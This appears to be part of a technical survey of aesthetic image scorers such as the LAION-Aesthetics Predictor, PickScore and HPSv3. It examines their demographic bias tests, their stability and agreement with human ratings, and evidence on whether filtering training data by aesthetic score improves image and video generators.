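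To allow for this, Xu shuffled the group labels many times and checked how often random groups differed as widely as the real ones. The apparent bias of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was not statistically significant by this test. Neither was any group difference for PickScore or ImageReward, after correction for the number of tests. Only HPSv2 showed a significant difference between groups. It scored lighter versions slightly higher for White and Middle Eastern faces, and darker versions slightly higher for Black faces. With just 30 faces in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, so the results for the other three scorers don't establish that they treat all groups alike.

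### Edits that leave the skin alone

A photograph's score might drop after a change in skin lightness simply because any edit lowers the score. Xu checked this with three placebo edits on the same 210 faces. One applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin, another rotated the hues of the whole picture by up to 30 degrees, and the third softened the whole picture, either with a standard blur or by shrinking it and enlarging it again. The table gives the fidelity index for each edit, where positive numbers are losses.

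| Scorer | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | +0.012 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Changing the lightness of the background lowered the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's score 0.81 times as much as changing the lightness of the skin. The confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.19, so the two effects could be equal. Blur lowered the score about six times as much as the skin edit did, but that ratio depends on the strengths chosen, since there is no natural way to match an amount of blur to a change in lightness.

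PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores than the originals, and ImageReward did the same for pictures with rotated hues. Both results are worrying for reasons unrelated to fairness. For example, a developer who selected images with PickScore and this neutral prompt could end up with blurrier pictures.

Xu concludes that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore have a "fidelity preference", meaning that they favour an original image over altered versions of it. But a scorer receives one image at a time, without the original, so it can't measure fidelity. It can only respond to something in the altered image, such as an unnatural colour or lost detail.

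The predictor may also be giving lower scores because the face doesn't match its surroundings. Darkening the background by ten points changes the contrast between the two in the same way as lightening the face by ten, and either edit can make the face look as though it came from another photograph. Changing the lightness of the whole picture would separate this explanation from an effect of skin tone itself, but it wasn't among the placebo edits. The hue rotation did change the whole picture evenly, and it lowered the score by less than half as much as the skin edit.

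Taylor and colleagues proposed describing the predictor as a measure of photorealism, and Xu presents this description as independent support for the fidelity preference. The support is weak because a scorer that penalises a badly edited photograph can still score a painting above an unedited photograph, and the museum results suggest it often does.

### Why the same method fails for body shape

Xu ran a similar test for body shape, widening or narrowing the torso by up to 20% in 54 synthetic pictures. Scores from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, PickScore and ImageReward peaked at the original width and fell in both directions. These results don't rule out a preference for thin or heavy bodies.

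But an edit like this also stretches pixels. The distortion is zero in the original and grows with any change in width, so a scorer that reacted only to distortion would produce the same peak. Within each picture, the score's correlation with distortion was −0.40, and its correlation with measured body width was almost exactly zero. The near-zero correlation is weak evidence, however, because the width measurement barely picked up the known edits, which explained only 2% of its variation.

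From this failure, Xu derives three requirements for testing an attribute by editing a single image. The edit must change the attribute without altering the pose, background or composition. It must also be reversible and leave few traces of its own. Finally, the attribute must be reliably measurable on a continuous scale. Skin lightness meets all three requirements, at least for shifts of up to 15 points, while body width meets none. Age and hairstyle would probably be difficult too, since changing either seems to require redrawing part of the picture.

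A small pilot with real people used 311 photographs of 62 athletes, along with measurements of their body shape. When Xu treated every photograph as independent, PickScore and ImageReward scores appeared to vary with body shape, but the effect disappeared when the scores were averaged for each person. The effect on LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores remained after averaging, but it shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer significant when Xu adjusted for height, sex and sport. Weightlifters differ from other athletes in clothes and setting as well as build, so the data couldn't separate the effect of body shape from that of sport. A cleaner test would photograph people of many builds in the same clothes and pose, against the same background.

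### Three different quantities

At first sight the three sets of results seem to conflict. Captions with "white" lost share in the top tier, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest, and lightening or darkening the skin in real photographs made little difference to which way the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's scores leaned. Part of the conflict disappears once the scorers are kept apart, because the rankings concern preference models. The rest disappears because the studies measured different quantities. A simple model of a picture's score makes this clearer:

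s = a(g) + f(d) + c

Here a(g) is the amount the scorer adds or subtracts because the person appears to belong to group g. f(d) is the effect of editing the skin's lightness by d, and c is the effect of everything else, such as the setting, lighting and camera quality.

Xu subtracts the original's score from its edited copy's score, which cancels a(g) and c and leaves f(d) − f(0). This removes a lot of confusion, but also any advantage or disadvantage that applies to a whole group. If a scorer deducted half a point from every photograph of a Black person, the curves for skin lightness could look exactly the same. People also recognise race from hair, facial features and other cues that a lightness edit doesn't change. This is one reason Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against using skin tone to stand for race. The other is that lighting affects measured skin tone.

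Abdel Magid and colleagues use matched pictures to try to measure a(g) directly, keeping c as constant as possible. This works only to the extent that the pictures match. The synthetic pictures in the skin test were a very poor guide to real faces, so it would be worth checking whether HPS and ImageReward rank racial groups the same way in real photographs. Xu says the skin test's results neither confirm nor refute those rankings.

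Taylor and colleagues count how often pictures with a given word in their captions pass a cut-off. This rate depends on a(g) and c, and on who writes the word and when. It is the least useful of the three measures for finding a cause, but it comes closest to showing what filtering does to a dataset, because a generator trains on whole pictures with their real captions. If pictures captioned "woman" pass more often because they are better portraits, the training data shifts just as much as if the scorer had rated them higher for showing women.

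There is good evidence that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's strictest tier contains more mentions of women than the 4.5 tier would predict, and some evidence that editing the lightness of real faces raises or lowers its scores only slightly. This evidence does not give us a(g), the difference in score when a person of one apparent race replaces a person of another. The Chicago Face Database, which Abdel Magid and colleagues used in another part of their work, contains portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender. Running the predictor on those portraits would take very little computing, and comparing its scores with ratings of the same pictures by people from several groups would show whether any gap matched ordinary human judgement or exceeded it.

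## How consistent are the scores, and with whose judgement do they agree?

A scorer can be consistent and still biased. One that took half a point off every abstract painting would do so every time. For an aesthetic scorer, reliability can mean at least four things:

- **Stability:** an image keeps roughly the same score after a harmless change, such as resizing, slight cropping or recompression.
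- **Agreement between scorers:** different scorers put the same images in much the same order.
- **Agreement with people:** the scores match people's ratings in datasets that the scorer wasn't trained on.
- **Ordering at the top:** the scorer can tell the best images from the merely good ones.

Researchers have measured agreement with people many times, but there is little evidence on stability or on ordering at the top.

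### Stability under resizing, cropping and recompression

There seems to be no published test of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor under these changes, but its design allows some predictions. CLIP shrinks large images, so reducing a picture from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024 first should make little difference. Mild recompression should also matter little, because JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and each block in a 1,024-pixel picture is less than two pixels wide after CLIP shrinks the picture.

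The effect of cropping is less predictable. CLIP uses only the central square of an image, which covers two-thirds of a photograph with the usual 3:2 shape. Trimming both sides equally without cutting into this square doesn't change the score, even if the trim cuts a person in half and people would notice, because the trimmed areas were never part of the predictor's input.

People care how a picture is cropped. *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) introduces a dataset of near-identical pictures, for which annotators ranked different crops of the same image. Mirroring is a better example of a harmless change than cropping. In a survey reported in *Brain-Inspired Deep Networks for Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2016), which used 20 highly rated AVA photographs, mirrored copies scored 0.99 on a scale where the original was 1.

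Older scorers reacted to changes of shape and size. *A-Lamp* (2017) describes a network that gave an original photograph a higher score than a shrunken or warped copy. *Pseudo-labelling and Meta Reweighting Learning for Image Aesthetic Quality Assessment* (2022) reports different scores for one image after stretching and shrinking. But stretching can make a photograph look worse, so a changed score may be justified, and neither result is strong evidence about scorers built on CLIP.

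Video can also test how stable the scores are, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. In *EZCAM*, Lan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a system to steer a camera towards attractive views. They recorded 96,700 camera paths through scenes from computer games and gave each frame the average score from three scorers: LAION's V1, a predictor based on SigLIP, and ArtiMuse. This average rose by about 2.5 points over a typical path, but it rose between neighbouring frames only 51% of the time. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the camera passing through worse views on its way to better ones. Random jitter in the scores could also contribute, and scoring video from a nearly still camera would reveal it.

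### Agreement between scorers

Lan and colleagues' three scorers agreed well about large differences. Across 35,700 of the paths, all three scored the last frame higher than the first in 99.68% of cases. V1's agreement was guaranteed because its scores had been used in selecting the paths, but the other two scorers were not used in the selection.

This result is weaker than the number of paths suggests, because the paths cover seven scenes from one game, *Black Myth: Wukong*, and lead to only nine final views. The experiment mostly shows that three scorers agree about those nine good views.

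The three scorers share a nominal scale of 0 to 10, but the median gain was 1.3 points for the SigLIP predictor, 1.9 for V1 and 4.1 for ArtiMuse, so their cut-offs aren't interchangeable.

*Projecting Beauty* (2026) found almost no agreement in a much harder setting. It compared several families of scorer by mapping their scores onto points in 3D scans of heritage sites and city streets. One family used text prompts, as the WaiT filter does, and the correlations between its average score and those of the other families ranged from −0.04 to +0.05. This may be partly because the researchers removed the effect of object type, such as "column" or "window", from the text-based scores, which would hide any agreement about which objects look good. The result doesn't show how the scorers would rank whole photographs.

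Agreement between scorers is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can share errors. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, includes quality ratings of 168 generated images. Scores from V2 of LAION's predictor had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5's ratings but only 0.44 with people's. V1's correlation with people's ratings was 0.38, but with so few images, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

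### Agreement with people's ratings

*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) tested several scorers on two sets of rated photographs, PARA and AADB. None of the scorers is known to have trained on either set. PARA has about 25 ratings per image and AADB has five. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and the average ratings, along with some results that other researchers reported.

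| Scorer | PARA | AADB |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| NIMA, a neural network from 2018 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Q-Align, a vision-language model trained to score images | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Aes-R1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Six open vision-language models, averaged | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| RED-Aes | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The LAION predictor does about as well as a network four years older, but clearly worse than recent models. Some of the newer models may have an unfair advantage, because the six open models could have been trained on PARA, as Jadhav and colleagues warn. Part of the gap between the columns may arise because AADB's scores average only five ratings each, which makes them noisier.

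The two specialised models near the bottom of the table are Aes-R1 and RED-Aes. Aes-R1, introduced in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (2025), learned from three other sets of rated images. RED-Aes, introduced in *Beyond Absolute Scores* (2026), learned by comparing images before and after editing. It averaged 0.73 across five rating sets without training on any of them.

A scorer that does well on its own dataset often does much worse on another. In *ArtiMuse*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of their scorer on AVA alone. It reached 0.83 on AVA, 0.70 on PARA, 0.42 on TAD66K (photographs and paintings grouped by theme) and 0.40 on ArtiMuse-10K (photographs, designs, paintings and generated images rated by experts).

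However, comparing 0.83 with 0.42 overstates how much changing datasets lowers the correlation. A version trained on TAD66K itself reached only 0.51, so most of the difference reflects how hard those ratings are to predict. On ArtiMuse-10K, training on the dataset raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.61. Relying on AVA therefore lowers the correlation more there, which is worrying for a developer filtering a mixture of photographs, designs and art.

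The LAION predictor's linear formula is probably not the main cause of its weak results. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), a single direction in one CLIP model's embeddings ranked AVA photographs with a correlation of 0.70. A more flexible model using the same embeddings reached 0.71, so a linear scorer could capture most of what those embeddings could predict about the ratings.

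Agreement with people also depends on whether the scorer is ranking single images or averages. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested their new scorer, the third version of HPS, alongside older ones. LAION's predictor ranked image generators much as people did, with a correlation of 0.76. But when people compared two images made from the same prompt, its scores matched their choice only 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Errors on single images largely cancel out when each generator's score is an average over many pictures. They don't cancel out in a training filter, which makes a separate decision about each image.

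The pairwise test is somewhat unfair to the predictor, which never receives the prompt, because people were also asked to consider how well each image fitted the prompt. Even so, the predictor narrowly beat ImageReward, which receives the prompt and scored 58.6%.

### Small inputs and old training data

CLIP's 224 × 224 input has about 5% as many pixels as a 1,024 × 1,024 image, and cropping a widescreen picture to a square removes 44% of its area. Newer scorers lose less of the image. HPSv3, for instance, resizes its training images to 448 pixels and keeps their original proportions.

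The ratings may not reflect fine detail either. *Charm* (2025), which presents a method for scoring images without cropping them, reports that AVA has the lowest image resolution of the datasets it compares. If the voters saw the photographs at about that size, they couldn't have rewarded detail visible only in a much larger file.

The age of the training images could matter as much as their resolution. The LAION predictor learned from contest photographs published by 2012 and from the output of early image generators. It agreed with people on 76.8% of pairs in HPDv2, an older preference dataset, and on 59.9% in HPDv3, which adds newer generators and high-quality photographs. But every scorer that Ma and colleagues tested, including their own, did worse on HPDv3, so the newer pairs may simply be harder.

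Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that newer ratings alone wouldn't fix the problem. They trained a CLIP-based preference model and a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same new data. The CLIP model scored 63.5% on HPDv3 and the larger model 76.9%. HPSv2, a CLIP model trained on the older data, scored 65.3%. The two newly trained models differ in size, design and probably input resolution, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the gap between their scores.

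### Why the order near a strict cut-off can be poor

A scorer with a good overall correlation can still rank the best images badly. To see why, let q be an image's quality (the average rating a large crowd would give it) and s its score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ = 0.62, about the LAION predictor's result on PARA. An image's expected quality is then ρs, and its actual quality varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), or 0.78.

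This error is the same size at every score, but a cut-off narrows the range of scores. If v is the standard deviation of the scores that remain, the correlation among the kept images is

ρ′ = ρv / √(ρ²v² + 1 − ρ²)

The table applies this formula to the shares of images that LAION's tiers keep.

| Cut-off | Share kept | v | Correlation among kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 0.62 |
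| 4.5 | 51% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 6.5 | 0.026% | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In this model, the scorer puts two random images in the right order 71% of the time when they come from the whole pool, but only about 55% of the time when they come from the 6.5 tier. If one standard deviation is half a point, as it roughly was for the large web images that Merchant and colleagues scored, an image at 6.0 has an 87% chance of being better than one at 5.0, but an image at 6.8 has only a 59% chance of being better than one at 6.6.

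The strict cut-off still raises average quality. Images in the 6.5 tier would be 2.3 standard deviations better than the pool's average. But the cut-off would also discard many images as good as those it keeps. With a correlation of 0.62, only about one in five images in the top 1% by score would also be in the top 1% by quality.

Real data could be better or worse than this. Some of the disagreement on PARA comes from random error in the ratings, which makes the scorer look less accurate than it is. But if a shortcut feature greatly raises the scores of one kind of picture, such pictures could be overrepresented in the top tier.

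Lan and colleagues' experiment supports the part of the model about large gaps. They showed 37 people 60 pairs of views, each consisting of a camera's starting view and a high-scoring view it reached within ten seconds. When people preferred one of the two, they chose the higher-scoring view 88.1% of the time, and V1 alone did almost as well, at 87.9%. These figures exclude the 611 of 2,220 responses that expressed no clear preference. People chose the higher-scoring view in 64% of all responses.

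No comparable measurement seems to exist for pictures that are all in the LAION predictor's top tier. The closest resource is Yang and colleagues' dataset, which has 32,217 images in 10,028 series, such as bursts of photographs and images generated from one prompt. Ten annotators compared each new pair, and the researchers dropped pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Yang and colleagues argue that scorers trained to separate very different images are poorly suited to comparing similar ones. But their dataset covers small differences between similar pictures of any quality, whereas selecting with a strict cut-off requires ranking different pictures that are all good.

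### What an average rating hides

Most scorers learn to predict an average rating, which doesn't show how much voters disagreed. A photograph that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the voters rate 2 and the other half rate 8. A cut-off of 5.5 would remove both, although half the voters rated the second one highly.

Murray and colleagues found that photographs in AVA with widely spread votes tended to have unconventional styles or subjects. The LAION predictor was trained only on average scores, so it couldn't learn to distinguish pictures that divide people from pictures that bore them. For many of its AI-generated training images, the "average" was a single person's rating.

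Average ratings are a poorer guide to individual taste in art than in photographs. The six models that Jadhav and colleagues combined had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of photographs in the PARA dataset, but only 0.60 with a typical individual's ratings. For individual ratings of artworks in another dataset, LAPIS, the correlation was 0.28.

Jadhav and colleagues then built a method that starts from a prediction of the average rating and adjusts it to one person's taste. Learning from 100 of that person's ratings raised the correlation by 0.04 for photographs and by 0.21 for artworks. On photographs, a person's own ratings helped more than ratings from randomly chosen people. So at least some disagreement is stable personal taste, because careless ratings wouldn't help predict what someone will like next.

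### HPSv3's annotators and its agreement filter

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that HPSv3's training data left out unconventional taste. They note that 88.95% of its annotators were aged 18 to 40, that annotators had to pass a test based on artists' choices, and that training used only pairs with more than 95% annotator confidence. The confidence filter discards disagreement, which is where they would expect unconventional preferences to appear.

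Ma and colleagues' paper confirms the age figure but shows that the filter covered only 652,000 of HPSv3's 1,522,000 training pairs, or 43%. The rest came from older preference datasets and from choices by users of Midjourney, an image generator.

The filter was also less strict than "95% confidence" suggests, because confidence is not simply the share of annotators who made the same choice. Ma and colleagues give an example in which eight of nine annotators (89%) agreed and the confidence was 0.98.

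Other steps also narrowed the range of taste. To pass the entrance test, annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 answers on pairs that 20 professional artists had judged. Someone who agreed with the artists on 70% of all pairs would fail about three times in four. Ma and colleagues also used their own aesthetic scorer to select 57,759 photographs from about 5 million, which probably removed many unconventional pictures before anyone compared them.

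Filtering for agreement is still useful because it removes many of the errors people make when they misread instructions, click at random or get tired. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes an image-comparison study that excluded 31 of 60 annotators, mostly for a poor understanding of probability. The remaining annotators expressed clearer preferences. But that study excluded people for misunderstanding the task, regardless of which pictures they liked, whereas an agreement filter can't distinguish a careless answer from a sincere minority view.

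An agreement filter also removes most close calls. If nine people compared each pair and at least eight had to agree, the filter would keep about 93% of the pairs on which 95% of the population agrees, but only 20% of those on which opinion is split 70 to 30. A model trained on the remaining pairs sees few examples of small differences, which matter most near a strict cut-off.

Asking annotators to judge some pairs twice would help to distinguish careless answers from sincere minority preferences, because the careless answers should change more often.

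### Whose ratings do multimodal models match?

Vision-language models are replacing simpler scorers, and their prompts can describe the viewer. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of these models on PARA, which records its raters' gender, age and education. The models judged each picture's technical quality, aesthetic appeal and the emotion it evoked. Some prompts began by naming a group, such as women or people aged 22 to 25, and others named none.

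Li and colleagues used three measures. Identity Frequency Disparity (IFD) shows how much a model's answers change with the named group:

IFD = Σ |p(k | g) − p(k)| / (C × K)

Here p(k | g) is the share of answer k, such as "positive", when the prompt names group g, and p(k) is the share of that answer across all groups in the same category, such as all age groups. The sum covers every answer and group. C is the number of categories, and K is the number of possible answers. An IFD of 0 means naming a group doesn't change the overall mix of answers.

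Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD) makes a similar comparison within each type of picture, such as portraits or night scenes. It is 0 if every group accounts for an equal share of each answer.

The Aesthetic Alignment Score (AAS) compares the model's answers with the group's real ratings. It takes the similarity between the two, S(g), and subtracts the average similarity for all groups in the category:

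AAS(g) = S(g) − average S

A positive score means that the model matches this group better than it matches the others on average.

When the prompt named no group, 17 of the 19 models matched women's judgements of aesthetic appeal better than men's. Seventeen matched people aged 22 to 25 more closely than other age groups, and 17 matched people with a university education more closely than those with other levels of education. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. A model may have learned to predict the overall average rating, in which case it could match a group best because that group's ratings are closest to the average.

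Naming a group in the prompt didn't reliably bring the models' answers closer to that group's. For emotions, 17 models were closest to women's answers when the prompt left gender out, but 17 were closest to men's when it was included. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the most, with its similarity to women's answers falling by 0.38 and its similarity to men's rising by 0.03.

IFD fell with model size in the InternVL2.5 family. On LAPIS's artworks, it was 0.47 for the model with 2 billion parameters, 0.44 for 4 billion, 0.36 for 8 billion, 0.29 for 26 billion and 0.20 for 38 billion. Model family mattered more than size, since Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had an IFD of 1.15.

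Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are fairer on both IFD and NRD, but their LAPIS results don't support this for NRD. For gender, NRD fell from 0.65 in the smallest of these InternVL2.5 models to 0.23 in the 26-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.47 in the largest. The largest model also had a higher NRD than the 4-billion-parameter model in all four categories (age, gender, geography and education).

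A low IFD isn't always desirable either. If two groups have different tastes, a model asked to predict each group's ratings should give different answers. A training filter normally scores images without specifying a viewer, so the results without a named group are more relevant to it. Li and colleagues didn't test the LAION predictor, which can't take a description of the viewer. Comparing its scores with each group's ratings in PARA would show which group's taste they match best.

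## Does filtering by aesthetic score produce a better generator?

A scorer that agrees only moderately with people can still be a useful filter if the images it removes would have made the generator worse. The direct test is to train two generators that differ only in the aesthetic cut-off for their training data, but few published experiments do this. Most change several filters at once, or change the amount of data along with its quality.

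### The case for filtering

Many developers still use aesthetic filters, including some with the resources to test whether filtering does harm. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes discarding images with missing or illegible text, then those that match their prompts poorly, and keeping the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score. In *Motif-Video 2B*, the cut-off removes only the lowest-scoring clips at first and becomes stricter at higher resolutions. *LTX-Video* (2025) reports setting a minimum score for the main training data and fine-tuning on only the most aesthetic content.

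Common practice is weak evidence, though, because developers also copy one another. *ALADDIN* (2026) presents a system that swaps the identity of a face in a picture. Training without the aesthetic and identity filters barely changed the results, but the developers kept the aesthetic cut-off so that their system would be comparable with an earlier one.

A better argument for filtering is that many low-scoring images are poor, as Merchant and colleagues found when they inspected their lowest score bands. Generators reproduce the faults of their training data. *LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports watermarks and blank borders in pictures from generators trained on unfiltered images. But a watermark detector and a check for blank areas would catch those two faults more directly than an aesthetic scorer.

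### Changing the aesthetic filter alone

Stability AI's researchers tested their filters separately before training a large video generator. *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023) reports that they trained models with different cut-offs and asked people to compare the videos each model made from 64 prompts. They chose to drop the 25% of clips with the lowest aesthetic scores. When comparing cut-offs for this filter, they gave visual quality more weight than how well the videos followed the prompts, so a developer with other priorities might have chosen a different cut-off.

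*Data-Juicer Sandbox* (2024) reports the best-controlled comparison. The researchers sorted video clips by aesthetic score into low, middle and high pools of equal size, so differences in the results can't come from the amount of data. They trained a text-to-video model on each pool and another on a random pool, using the same amount of computing. Compared with the random-pool model, average benchmark performance was 0.98% lower for the low pool, 0.13% higher for the middle pool and 0.96% higher for the high pool.

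Filtering by aesthetic score produces a small gain, and it didn't add to the gains from other filters. Selecting clips that matched their captions and had low scores for sexual content improved performance by 2.48%. The aesthetic filter was the best of the three on its own, but adding it to the other two cut the improvement to 1.88%. The researchers left it out when they trained a larger model.

These experiments used pools of about 40,000 clips and measured which clips are best when the quantity is fixed. A developer who filters a collection usually ends up with less data and has to decide whether the better average is worth having fewer clips.

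### Filtering more strictly during pretraining

Liang and colleagues studied this trade-off with 110 million images. They trained the same image generator from scratch on subsets of different sizes. They wanted strong baselines for a method that labels poor images instead of removing them. The table shows their results at 512 × 512 pixels.

| Share kept | Minimum aesthetic score | GenEval | DPG-Bench | FID (lower is better) |
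|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 3.0 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | None | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

GenEval and DPG-Bench test how well pictures follow prompts. GenEval uses short prompts about objects, colours and positions, and DPG-Bench uses long, detailed ones. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the generated pictures with a reference set. A neural network turns every picture into a list of features, and then

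FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A low FID means that the generated pictures resemble the reference set as a group. It doesn't necessarily mean that people like them.

Mild filtering did slightly better than no filtering, and the strictest filter did worst on all three measures. However, Liang and colleagues tightened the filters for watermarks, sharpness and information content along with the aesthetic filter. They also applied the same brightness limits to every filtered subset. Keeping 65% of the data worked better than keeping 80%, but both subsets had an aesthetic cut-off of 3.0, so the aesthetic filter can't explain that difference.

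Repetition may also have hurt the generator trained on the smallest subset. If every run followed the main training schedule of 150,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, that generator trained on each image in the 5% subset about 56 times, compared with fewer than three times per image for the full set.

The ranking also depended on the measure. In a smaller version of the generator, the strictest filter gave a better FID than no filter (14.9 against 15.4) but a worse GenEval score (55.0 against 60.8).

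A higher score doesn't always mark a better training image, even when the score is meant to measure usefulness for training. In *Alchemist*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate images by their effect on a generator's error on separate validation images. Training on half of a 30-million-image LAION dataset, selected with these ratings, produced a better generator than training on the whole dataset for the same number of passes. Taking the highest-rated images worked less well than discarding the top of the ranking and sampling mostly from the middle and lower-middle. Many of the highest-rated images showed objects on plain backgrounds, which the generator learned quickly and then gained little from. These ratings aren't aesthetic scores, so the result isn't evidence that beautiful images make poor training data.

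### What the MOSS-Image filter removed

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that the company MOSI.AI built for posters, infographics and other text-heavy images. Early in the project, its developers tested an extra filter on 1.18 billion image records from ReLAION, a cleaned-up release of LAION's data. The filter kept 513 million of them, or 43.35%. The developers then trained one small model on the unfiltered set and another on the filtered set, each for 1.6 million steps at 256 × 256 pixels.

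| Measure | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 82.420 | 82.411 |
| GenEval | 0.6484 | 0.6244 |
| OneIG, average of five scores | 0.4363 | 0.3482 |
| OneIG, text rendering only | 0.5243 | 0.1180 |
| Fréchet measure (lower is better) | 2.4126 | 3.2184 |

MOSI.AI concluded that the filter reduced overall quality and left it out of the final training pipeline. None of the filter's criteria is an aesthetic score, so this result isn't direct evidence against aesthetic filtering. An image had to meet limits on size, shape, brightness, colour saturation and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). Watermarks had to cover less than a tenth of it, and it needed a "natural score" of at least 0.2. The natural score might overlap with an aesthetic score, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

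Text rendering accounts for about 92% of the fall in the OneIG score. OneIG averages five scores, so the drop of 0.406 in text rendering lowers the average by 0.081, out of a total fall of 0.088. The filter probably removed many of the images a generator needs to learn to render text. A page of print may be too bright to pass, and a watermark detector could flag a large caption as a watermark.

An aesthetic cut-off could do similar damage, because the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor also tends to give text-heavy images low scores. This is a reasonable worry for anyone building a generator for posters or slides, but it is only inferred from the scores.

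The filtered model did worse at all 32 checkpoints on the Fréchet measure, which extends FID to six sets of features, but MOSI.AI warns that the measure may be unfair when training datasets differ. The measure's name suggests that its reference images come from LAION. If so, the model trained on the broader LAION sample had an advantage. The "unfiltered" data had also already passed ReLAION's checks for unsafe images and watermarks, so the experiment compares two levels of filtering.

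### Selected and rejected video clips

*VidaForge* (2026) comes closer to answering the question because its filters include an aesthetic score. The researchers split 716,000 video clips into 352,000 that passed the filters and 364,000 that failed. They trained the video generator Wan 2.1 from scratch three times on each of four datasets. Every run processed about 580,000 clips in total, so it went through the smaller datasets twice. The table gives average results on VBench, a benchmark that combines 16 automatic measures of generated video.

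| Dataset | Distinct clips | VBench total | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (passed and failed) | 580,000 | 60.64 | 29.79 |
| Selected (passed) | 290,000 | 59.74 | 29.30 |
| Random half of Mixed | 290,000 | 59.48 | 29.24 |
| Rejected (failed) | 290,000 | 59.42 | 28.74 |

With equal numbers of clips, training on selected clips beat training on randomly chosen ones by 0.26 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Training once on the whole collection beat training twice on the selected half in all three matched pairs of runs, by 0.53 to 1.15 points. The mixed dataset produced the highest average for aesthetic quality, although half of its clips had failed the filters. All these generators were at an early stage of training and couldn't yet make coherent videos consistently, so the order could change with longer training.

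VidaForge doesn't compare training with and without the aesthetic filter. Its researchers applied that filter together with others for exposure and contrast, motion, visible text and duplicates, and they list this as a limitation. The aesthetic cut-off was also very low, at a rescaled score of 0.1, or 1.9 on the scorer's original scale of 1 to 10. Of the rejected clips, 12.4% failed the aesthetic rule first, which is about 6% of all clips, whereas exposure and contrast accounted for 45.9% of rejections. The result therefore mostly reflects the other filters and the value of having more distinct clips.

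The researchers have released 3.1 million clips, including low-scoring ones, with all their scores. Anyone with enough computing power could use them to test the aesthetic filter alone.

### Strict selection for fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, a generator has already learned what thousands of things look like, so a small dataset can improve its style without having to teach it those things. Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Stable Diffusion models on only 3,350 images in *Alchemist*, a Yandex project unrelated to Ding and colleagues' method of the same name.

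They started with about 10 billion web images and removed unsafe, small, damaged, watermarked and unattractive ones, followed by near-duplicates. A technical quality model cut the remainder to about 300 million. Startsev and colleagues set its threshold with care, because they wanted to avoid a bias towards narrow subjects such as architecture and interiors. To choose the final images, about one in 90,000 of those left, they used a pretrained image generator as the scorer:

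1. They add some noise to an image and give it to the generator with a fixed list of keywords, including "complex", "aesthetic", "bokeh effect" and "blurry".
2. For each keyword m and each attention layer l, the generator computes a map of how strongly each part of the image relates to the keyword. The overall strength of this map is N(l, m).
3. The researchers had sorted 1,000 images by hand into higher and lower quality. For every combination of layer and keyword, they count the pairs in which the better image has the larger N.
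4. They keep the K combinations with the highest counts and add up their strengths to score a new image x:

f(x) = Σ N(l, m), summed over the K chosen combinations

The method still depends on human taste, since the 1,000 hand-sorted images determine which combinations qualify. It also selects for a particular mixture of beauty, colour and moderate complexity, whereas most aesthetic scorers predict a general rating.

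For comparison, Startsev and colleagues replaced this last step with existing estimators of aesthetics, technical quality and complexity, and selected the same number of images. They also drew a control set of 3,350 images at random from the large images in LAION's 6.5 tier. Three annotators compared pictures from the fine-tuned models, and the table shows how often they preferred the model trained on the Alchemist set.

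| Model | Prompt match, against estimators | Aesthetics, against estimators | Fidelity, against estimators | Prompt match, against LAION | Aesthetics, against LAION | Fidelity, against LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 78% | 54% | 62% | 47% | 60% | 45% |
| SD 2.1 | 80% | 53% | 68% | 49% | 56% | 52% |
| SDXL | 84% | 63% | 68% | 49% | 58% | 57% |
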